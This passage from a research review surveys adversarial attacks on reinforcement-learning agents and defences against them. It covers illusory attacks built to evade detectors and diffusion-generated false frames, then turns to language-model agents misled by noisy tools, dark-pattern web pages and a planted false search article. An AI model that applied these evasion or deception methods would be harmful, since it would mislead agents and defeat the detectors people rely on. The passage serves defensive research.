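| WocaR | 21 | 21 | −21 | 31.2 | 24.9 | 21.6 |
| Purification | 19.9 | 19.9 | **19.3** | 28.8 | 28.6 | 28.8 |
| Purification, faster model | 20.8 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 31.2 | **30.8** | **28.9** |

Purification lowers scores slightly in Pong when the attack is weak or absent, but it is the only defence that still works under the strong attack in both games. WocaR's 21.6 in Freeway is weak evidence of a good defence, because that agent walks forward whatever it sees. The purifying agents didn't need to know the attack's strength in advance. Sun and Zheng trained them against changes of 1/255 and used the same policies throughout.

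In Pong, purification accounted for nearly all of the improvement. An ordinary DQN agent with purified images averaged 18.8 under the strong attack, and adding pessimism raised this to 19.3, a difference smaller than the variation between episodes. Only the grid world results clearly support Sun and Zheng's claim that combining the two ideas is important.

### What would the adversary gain?

Pessimism gives the worst state in the set full weight, even if the adversary would have had no reason to send that report there. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, weigh the possible states by the adversary's likely motives instead. They define the adversarial counterfactual error as

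V(o) − U(b),

where V(o) is the return the agent could expect if the observation o were true and nobody interfered, and U(b) is the return it can expect under attack, given its belief b. The agent uses the same policy in both cases. Their training method minimizes a related quantity that is easier to estimate:

δ(o, b) = R(o, a) − R(b, a) + γE[δ(o′, b′)].

R(b, a) is the average reward for action a over the states in the belief. The designer chooses a weight λ, which sets how much δ counts relative to the agent's ordinary return.

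For example, a driver sees a clear road but believes there is only a 70% chance that it is clear. Accelerating earns 1 on a clear road and 0 otherwise, and braking always earns 0.5. Counting only the current step, δ is 0.3 for accelerating and 0 for braking, so braking scores 0.5 for any λ. With λ = 1, accelerating scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the driver accelerates. With λ = 2, it scores 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so the driver brakes.

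The more successful of two ways to form the belief, called A3B, gives each nearby state s the score

z(s) = D(o, s) / D(o*, s).

D measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ between two states, and o* is the most disruptive report the adversary could have sent from s. A state's score is close to 1 if o is nearly as disruptive as o*, and close to 0 if o is much less disruptive. The belief gives each state a probability proportional to e raised to its score. If there are only two possible states, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, their probabilities are 69% and 31%.

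These weights differ only mildly between states. If o* is the most disruptive report, no state can get more than e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of another. The observed state always scores 0, so the belief suits an agent under attack better than one that is not. The main version uses only the latest observation, although Belaire and colleagues also tried one that combines several with an LSTM.

The table shows average scores on simulated robots under PA-AD attacks. Protected is a rival defence that trains several policies, then uses hundreds of complete runs against the attacker to learn which to use.

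| Robot | PPO | WocaR | Protected, no adaptation | A3B | Protected, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −388 | 4,148 | 2,331 | **4,478** | 4,411 |
| Walker2d | 427 | 3,895 | 4,480 | 4,931 | **5,803** |
| Hopper | 167 | 2,387 | 2,210 | 2,580 | **2,896** |
| Ant | −121 | 2,779 | 3,103 | 3,205 | **4,312** |

A3B scores best on every robot among the agents that don't adapt. With adaptation, Protected scores best on three of the four. Belaire and colleagues exclude those results from the comparison because a self-driving car can't crash hundreds of times while it learns about its attacker. That objection is fair for cars, but adaptation may be practical where a single failure does little harm.

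### Surprise as a warning

An agent with a world model can compare each observation with what the model expected. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, measure the difference as

surprise = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)].

Here p is the model's prediction of the latent state z from the history h, q is its estimate from both h and the observation x, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two distributions differ. An agent with several sensors uses surprise to decide which to ignore.

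1. The program calculates the surprise from each sensor alone and ranks the sensors.
2. It switches them off one after another, starting with the most surprising, and recalculates the surprise each time.
3. The agent acts on the combination with the lowest surprise.

With seven sensors, the method takes 14 calculations, while checking every combination would take 128. The world model trains with randomly missing sensors, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself be surprising. In tests in the driving simulator CARLA, up to five sensors failed at once, but at least one always remained intact. The agent generally kept higher scores than an ordinary Dreamer agent and one trained on noisy data, although delayed images hurt all three agents' performance.

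An agent with a single camera has no other sensor to fall back on. It rejects an image when the world model reconstructs it unusually badly, with a threshold five standard deviations from the average error on clean images. It then continues with the state the model predicted. Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried other tests for rejecting images, including surprise and a classifier trained to recognize Gaussian noise. These are the driving scores with 75% of the images corrupted:

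| Test for rejecting images | Gaussian noise | Colour fringes | Jitter | Glare | Blocked view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | **572** | −188 | −466 | −578 | **484** |
| Surprise | 242 | **106** | **72** | **100** | 276 |

The classifier scored much higher than surprise on the noise it was trained on and on blocked views, but its score collapsed on the other three types of corruption. Surprise had mediocre but positive scores on all five. In a separate test with Cosmos, a large video-generating model, rejecting corrupted frames raised the average quality of the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810. That score measures how good the video looks, not how well an agent would act on it.

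All these failures were accidental. Surprise is less reliable against an adversary, who can choose false observations that match the world model's predictions. The filter could also reject an accurate image of something rare, such as a child running into the road.

### False histories that look normal

The adversary in the corridor that always adds 2 exploits this gap, since its reports obey the dynamics perfectly. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, give a precise definition of attacks that are hard to detect. Let ρ be the probability distribution over the histories of observations and actions that the victim would experience without an attack, and ρ′ the distribution with one. An attack is ε-illusory if it minimizes the victim's return subject to

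KL(ρ ‖ ρ′) ≤ ε.

The best possible test for an attack compares the probabilities of the observed history under ρ and ρ′. In a perfect illusory attack, the adversary alters observations but keeps the divergence between ρ and ρ′ at 0. Every history is then equally likely with and without the attack, so this test can't detect it, and neither a better detector nor a longer history would help.

The two-state example used to explain the SA-MDP contains such an attack. When the adversary swaps every report, the victim still sees As and Bs equally often and in random order, as it would without an attack. It could discover the swap from its rewards, but Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim has no independent reward signal after training and must infer how well it is doing from its observations.

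An adversary may have to do less damage to stay undetectable. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' one-step example, the first state occurs with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Swapping every report lowers the victim's return from 1 to 0, but the victim then sees the first state two thirds of the time, which makes the attack detectable. A perfect attack misreports the first state every time and the second state half the time. The victim then sees the first state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack, and its return is 1/6.

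The perfect attacks on simulated control tasks relied on symmetry. If a pole starts out leaning left, the adversary shows it leaning right by the same amount, then simulates how this imaginary pole would respond to the victim's actions. The victim balances the imaginary pole while the real one falls over. Both starting positions are equally likely, so the false observations look normal.

The researchers trained the other illusory attacks with a penalty for reports that broke the expected dynamics. The table shows how often a detector raised the alarm and, in brackets, the victim's average reward. They tuned the detector to give false alarms in 3% of clean episodes.

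| Task | No attack | Ordinary SA-MDP attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2% (−189) | 100% (−1,387) | 3.6% (−980) | 3.0% (−1,205) |
| CartPole | 3.2% (500) | 100% (9) | 3.7% (11) | 3.1% (30) |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% (2,595) | 100% (−1,644) | 0% (−241) | 2.9% (6) |
| Hopper | 2.8% (958) | 95.6% (−762) | 1.6% (−261) | 3.1% (679) |

The learned attacks did nearly as much harm as the ordinary one in CartPole and less in the other tasks, but the detector rarely detected them. The perfect attacks had a larger budget for changing observations, so their rewards aren't directly comparable. The mirror trick did fairly little damage on Hopper.

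Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed ten graduate students a normal example of the pendulum and the pole, then asked them whether the systems in a series of short videos were the same as in the examples. The students judged 34.2% of the clean videos to be different, 32.4% of those with an illusory attack and 81.4% of those with an ordinary SA-MDP attack. The gap between the two kinds of attack is large, but ten people are too few to show that people flag illusory attacks no more often than clean videos, and some of the clips lasted only ten frames.

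These attacks leave no sign in the observation history that the observations are false. To defeat them, the victim needs independent information about the true state, from a sensor the adversary can't reach or a reward the victim can trust.

### Changing what an image means

Simulating a false history is harder with images because the adversary has to generate every frame, but diffusion models make this possible. Sun and Zheng, who proposed purification, later worked with two colleagues on SHIFT, an attack that defeats it (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*).

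Purification moves a corrupted image towards a nearby image that the game could produce. This works if the nearest such image is the true one. SHIFT generates a clean image of a different game state, so purifying it returns the false image.

1. Before the attack, a diffusion model learns from clean runs to generate the next image from the last four images and actions.
2. During the attack, the program starts from noise and lets the model denoise it into a plausible next image.
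3. At each denoising step, the program nudges the image so that the victim will choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state.
4. It also nudges the image towards ones that an autoencoder trained on clean images can reconstruct well, which keeps it realistic.

The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O continues from the true history. For example, as a car approaches a crossing, SHIFT-O can remove a pedestrian and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. SHIFT-I continues from the false images that the victim has already seen, so it can show the car past the crossing when the car hasn't passed it.

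These are average scores when the attacks altered every image. The first defence is Sun and Zheng's, and the second, DMBP, purifies each image using earlier ones. The "no attack" column gives the score of a plain DQN agent.

| Environment | No attack | Sun and Zheng, SHIFT-O | Sun and Zheng, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −20.6 | −21 | −14 | −20.6 |
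| Freeway | 34.1 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 22 | 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −116 | −303 | −185 | −302 |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Against Sun and Zheng's defence in Freeway, attacks that changed each pixel by up to 15/255 left the agent with scores of about 29. The best of these attacks changed the agent's action in 10% of steps, while SHIFT-I changed it in 51%. The comparison is uneven because SHIFT has no limit on how much it may change a pixel. A belief set that assumes observations were changed only slightly may therefore exclude the true state.

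Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off that gives the defender some help. An attacker wants to change what the image means while staying consistent with the victim's history and close to the truth, but no known attack does all three well. When SHIFT-O removes a pedestrian, the disappearance contradicts the previous image. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps but drifts so far from reality that a single trustworthy image would expose it. Small changes to pixels stay close to both the history and the truth, but they rarely change the meaning.

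### What memory can guarantee

The experiments test particular attacks, so they can't show how well an agent with memory could do against every possible adversary. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues study this question in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026), for SA-MDPs in which the agent and the adversary can both remember everything they have seen.

They first use the earlier three-state example to prove that there may be no policy, even a history-dependent one, that is best from every starting state. Such a policy would have to guarantee 100 from state 3, as always taking the first action does, and at least 50 from state 1, as tossing a coin does.

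1. Suppose the agent starts in state 1 and the adversary reports the truth. The first action earns nothing there, so at some point the agent must be willing to try the second. Until then it has only seen "state 1" and taken the first action.
2. Now suppose it starts in state 3, where the adversary may also report "state 1". If the adversary keeps doing so, the agent sees exactly the same history and may try the second action at the same moment.
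3. In state 3, the second action earns 0 instead of 1, so the agent's expected return is below 100.

A longer memory doesn't help, because the adversary can reproduce in state 3 whatever the agent would honestly have seen in state 1.

If the designer specifies how likely each starting state is, a best policy does exist. It is half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. To compute one, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, for which a solution method already existed. In such a game, only one player sees the true state. Both players move at the same time, whereas in an SA-MDP they take turns, so the conversion splits each step in two.

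1. In the first half-step, the adversary chooses a report from the allowed set. The agent has only a dummy action, which does nothing.
2. In the second half-step, the agent chooses a real action and the adversary has only a dummy one. The environment then moves to its next state.

Each half-step discounts by √γ, and the conversion divides the rewards by √γ to compensate. With γ = 0.81, a reward R in the first step becomes R/0.9, which is discounted to 0.9 × R/0.9 = R. Every pair of policies therefore has the same return in both games. The solver keeps a lower and an upper limit on the best guaranteed return and explores possible histories until the two are close enough.

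In a two-step game that the researchers could also solve by hand, the agent's value is 0.25 when neither the agent nor the adversary has memory and 0 when both do. The agent can always ignore its own memory, so the loss must come from the adversary's memory, which lets it adapt its false observations to the agent's first action.

Atari Freeway gave the opposite result. The researchers looked 12 decisions ahead, with each action lasting 30 frames. In the standard game, the agent could follow a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen, so false observations had no effect. The researchers therefore created two equally likely starting situations that looked similar enough for the adversary to make the agent mistake one for the other. The agent's expected return was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.759 with an adversary when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did. Giving both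 sides memory thus recovered about 59% of the lost return.

The solver took about two seconds on Freeway, because many of the game's states are equivalent and can be merged. Randomly generated games took much longer. With four actions per step, 8-step games took 52 seconds on average, and 10-step games took 2,200 seconds and 8.6 gigabytes of memory. Kaplowitz and colleagues suggest that approximate methods, such as neural networks trained by self-play, could handle longer games, but these methods would not have the solver's guarantee.

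## Language-model agents with unreliable tools

Agents built on language models have a long memory by design. Before each action, the model takes as input a text containing the task, all its past actions and their results. It acts by writing requests to tools, such as a search engine, a web browser or a shop's order database. The surrounding software carries out each request and adds the result to the text before the model continues.

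Each new piece of text is an observation. It may be a tool's output, a web page, a message from the user or a note the agent wrote earlier. The true state includes what the user really wants, what the database contains and whether each service is working.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to return a keyboard, and the agent looks up the order. The lookup may fail with an error message, return pages of unrelated orders, or return a tidy record with the wrong price. The agent can tell from an error message that something is wrong, but a wrong price looks just like a correct one.

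### Learning from whole attempts

To train such an agent, developers let a language model attempt many tasks. A checking program or a second model rewards each attempt at the end, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

It makes actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and actions in other attempts less likely, using clipped updates like PPO's. Two later variants are DAPO, which allows larger increases in an action's probability, and GSPO, which clips changes to whole responses rather than to single words or word fragments.

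### What noise costs

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added noise to simulated customer service, everyday services such as food delivery, and question answering with search. The user noise included vague and contradictory requests. The tool noise included failed calls, truncated results, false information and irrelevant padding. A language model wrote the noise, following instructions the researchers had tuned to lower the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while leaving every task solvable. They then used the same instructions to test all 24 models.

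Scores fell by 20.8% on average, and tool noise did more harm than user noise. In customer service, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 72% with user noise and to 61% with tool noise. A model can often guess what a muddled customer meant, but not what a database contains. Failed calls were the most harmful kind of tool noise.

The paper also reports that models with explicit reasoning are less robust in most scenarios because they produce elaborate explanations for the noise, but its customer service results don't support this. Of eight models tested with and without reasoning, six lost a smaller share of their score to tool noise with reasoning. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost 22% with reasoning and 32% without.

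### NoisyAgent

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, introduced NoisyAgent, a method that adds similar noise during training.

1. Training starts without noise. The agent makes a group of attempts at each task.
2. Later, some attempts have a simulated customer who is vague, changes their mind or adds irrelevant details. The task itself stays the same, so the reward is still valid.
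3. In other attempts, a language model alters some of the tool results. It replaces them with errors, cuts them short, or adds false or useless information.
4. The program calculates advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts, then updates the agent with GSPO.
5. When the success rate under one type of noise comes within five percentage points of the clean rate, the program makes that noise harsher and more common. At most half of the attempts are noisy.

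Calculating advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts in step 4 changes how much the agent learns from each success. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed but only one of four noisy ones does. In a single group of eight, every success has an advantage of 1. In separate groups, each clean success has an advantage of 0.58 and the noisy success has 1.73, so the agent learns most from the attempt that succeeded despite the noise.

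Chen and colleagues trained two sizes of the model Qwen3, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The scores are success rates in per cent, averaged over six kinds of task. The noisy scores come from AgentNoiseBench and the clean ones from the original benchmarks, τ²-Bench and VitaBench.

| Training | 8B, noisy | 8B, clean | 32B, noisy | 32B, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 19.3 | 21.5 | 28.7 |
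| GRPO | 21.3 | 28.0 | 27.0 | 35.1 |
| DAPO | 20.9 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 35.7 |
| GSPO | 22.1 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 35.9 |
| NoisyAgent | **25.9** | **29.9** | **32.1** | **37.7** |

NoisyAgent scores highest on all six kinds of task, with and without noise. Its lead without noise is small.

Chen and colleagues write that the gains from ordinary reinforcement learning shrink substantially under noise. This is clearest in food delivery, where GSPO raised the smaller model's score by 7.5 points without noise and 4.25 with it. Over all six kinds of task, the gains were 9.3 points without noise and 7.2 with it. The noisy scores also started lower, so GSPO raised both scores by almost half of their starting values.

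The researchers then removed parts of the method and retested the smaller model on food delivery:

| Version | Noisy | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | **21.5** | **22.25** |
| Noise of fixed difficulty | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| No noise in training | 16.0 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| No training | 11.75 | 13.75 |

An agent trained with noise in every attempt did worse under noise than one trained without any, so the clean attempts were essential. The schedule added only 1.5 points, which may be chance. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a similar danger from making random tool calls fail during training. A small model tolerated low failure rates, but at 10% it learned more slowly and did worse in tests.

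In one of NoisyAgent's test conversations, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse, and some tool calls failed with errors. The untrained model identified both items and got the customer's confirmation, but then started recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. NoisyAgent completed both returns. In 78% of 23 tasks where only NoisyAgent succeeded, the untrained model also gathered the right information but didn't take the final step. However, this compares NoisyAgent with an untrained model, so ordinary training might have fixed the same problem.

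It is also unclear how well the results carry over to unfamiliar tasks. The paper's main text describes synthetic training tasks, but its appendix lists tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the same benchmarks used for testing. Training and testing also use nearly the same categories of noise.

### Notes that reinforce themselves

Many agents keep notes between conversations, and a wrong note can prevent the agent from discovering its mistake. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose calls to a service, API X, repeatedly time out. The agent writes down "API X failed" and stops using it. If the service was only overloaded for a few minutes, the agent never finds out, because it would have to call the service again to see that it works.

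Their method, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions, each with a probability. A new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9. When an observation supports it, its probability p becomes

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a limit of 0.99,

where Δ is the strength of the new evidence, as judged by a language model. Suppose "API X is down" starts at 0.7 and another timeout has a strength of 0.5. The probability rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If the service then replies that it has received too many requests, BeliefMem adds "API X is temporarily overloaded" and lowers the first conclusion to 0.25. The agent later sees both conclusions and has a reason to try again.

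These numbers are not a Bayesian belief and need not add up to 1. The formula also treats every timeout as independent evidence. Three more timeouts during the same brief outage would raise a value of 0.7 to 0.96, although they add little information beyond the first.

Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. On LoCoMo, BeliefMem's answers had an average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answers) of 42.4 with GPT-4o-mini and 42.9 with GPT-4o. The best scores for Mem0, the strongest competing method, were 41.0 and 39.7.

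On ALFWorld, agents with BeliefMem completed 58.7% of tasks using notes from 3,000 expert demonstrations, and 59.9% using notes from 1,500. ReadAgent, the best competing method, completed 54.0% with all 3,000, and an agent without memory completed 22.4%. BeliefMem's advantage over ReadAgent is uncertain, because it scored only 50.4% to 53.3% with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 demonstrations.

Storing alternative conclusions helped. Success on ALFWorld fell to 28.7% when the researchers stored just the most likely conclusion, but only to 51.8% when they stored every conclusion and hid the probabilities. The probabilities mattered more on LoCoMo, where hiding them lowered the F1 score with GPT-4o-mini from 42.4 to 28.5.

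Liao and colleagues also planted 102 false conclusions in the ALFWorld memory, then supplied a random mixture of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of them as a memory that stored single conclusions. But the correct observations arrived regardless of what the agent did. In the API example, the agent gets such evidence only if it calls the service again, and none of these experiments tested whether an agent would do that.

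### Pages designed to mislead

The faults so far were mostly accidents or imitations of accidents, but web pages can also be designed to mislead. A dark pattern is a design that steers visitors towards something they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for expensive shipping. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 based on real websites. Every task could be finished while avoiding the dark pattern. On the generated pages, the agents fell for it in 60% to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for people. With the dark patterns removed, the same agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks.

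Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, added traps to 45 shopping tasks. The agents received either a brief warning that websites may be untrustworthy or detailed safety rules, which included checking the basket and the total. The table shows how often two of the five agents acted unsafely after reaching a trap, in per cent:

| Trap | GPT-5.1, warning | GPT-5.1, rules | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, warning | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, rules |
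|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up advertisement | 0 | 0 | 62 | 41 |
| Pop-up tailored to the task | 2 | 0 | 100 | 89 |
| Unrequested item in the basket | 100 | 11 | 100 | 27 |
| Total raised by 20% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Link to the wrong page | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.1 ignored the pop-ups but paid the inflated total every time, even with a rule against it. It detected the overcharge more often when the total was 1.5 or 2 times too high. With the rules, it avoided most unrequested items but completed only 9% of the affected purchases, down from 53%.

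A false search result can mislead an agent just as effectively. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small imitation internets about invented events, so that agents couldn't answer from what they already knew. They then placed one false but plausible article, written for the question, at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could still find the truthful articles and could use tools for up to 100 rounds. It made 6.6 tool calls per question, compared with 6.5 without the false article, and the agents remained confident in their wrong answers. People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though the sample was small.

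The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may do better.

### From random faults to chosen ones

Training an agent on random faults may not teach it to resist deception, because faults and deception can call for opposite responses. The agent should usually try again after a timeout, but it should stop when a shop adds a hidden charge. Chen and colleagues did not test NoisyAgent on deceptive web pages, and the three studies of such pages did not include agents trained on random faults.

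NoisyAgent's results on AgentNoiseBench are partial evidence, because the benchmark's noise was tuned to hurt performance. But it was tuned against o3, not NoisyAgent, and the scores don't separate misleading tool results from failed calls.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with a 3-billion-parameter model. In some tasks, the wrong tool had a tempting name that ended in "Fast" or "Budget", or the tools' descriptions were misleading. An agent with ordinary training chose correctly in 18.8% of these cases. Training with typing errors, reworded descriptions and decoy tools, but no misleading labels, raised this to 23.0%. Including misleading labels as well, without enlarging the training set, raised it to 30.3%. Training on the other faults therefore accounted for a little over a third of the total improvement. The misleading labels followed fixed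 rules, so this still did not test the agent against an adversary that adapts to it.

Training on other problems also helped an agent handle failed calls. Zhou and colleagues trained the agent on altered requests and tool descriptions, including misleading ones, but never on failed calls. It gave up less often after an error than an agent with ordinary training, and failed calls lowered its accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for the other agent. *Bench2Robust* (2026) points out that this test used only one failure per task, always on the first call.

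The alternative is to train on deception itself. *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUDE, a second model that checks each click before the agent makes it. In training, approving a deceptive click carries ten times the basic penalty for rejecting a legitimate one. DUDE also receives written lessons drawn from its past mistakes. With DUDE, an agent based on the model UI-TARS fell for deceptive elements in 1.5% of tasks instead of 23.5%, and its success rate rose from 43.5% to 58.0%. A smaller checking model prevented every deceptive click but lowered the success rate to 35.5%. DUDE used the written lessons in the main comparison, so the results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The test pages also stayed the same, so designers could not adapt them to DUDE.
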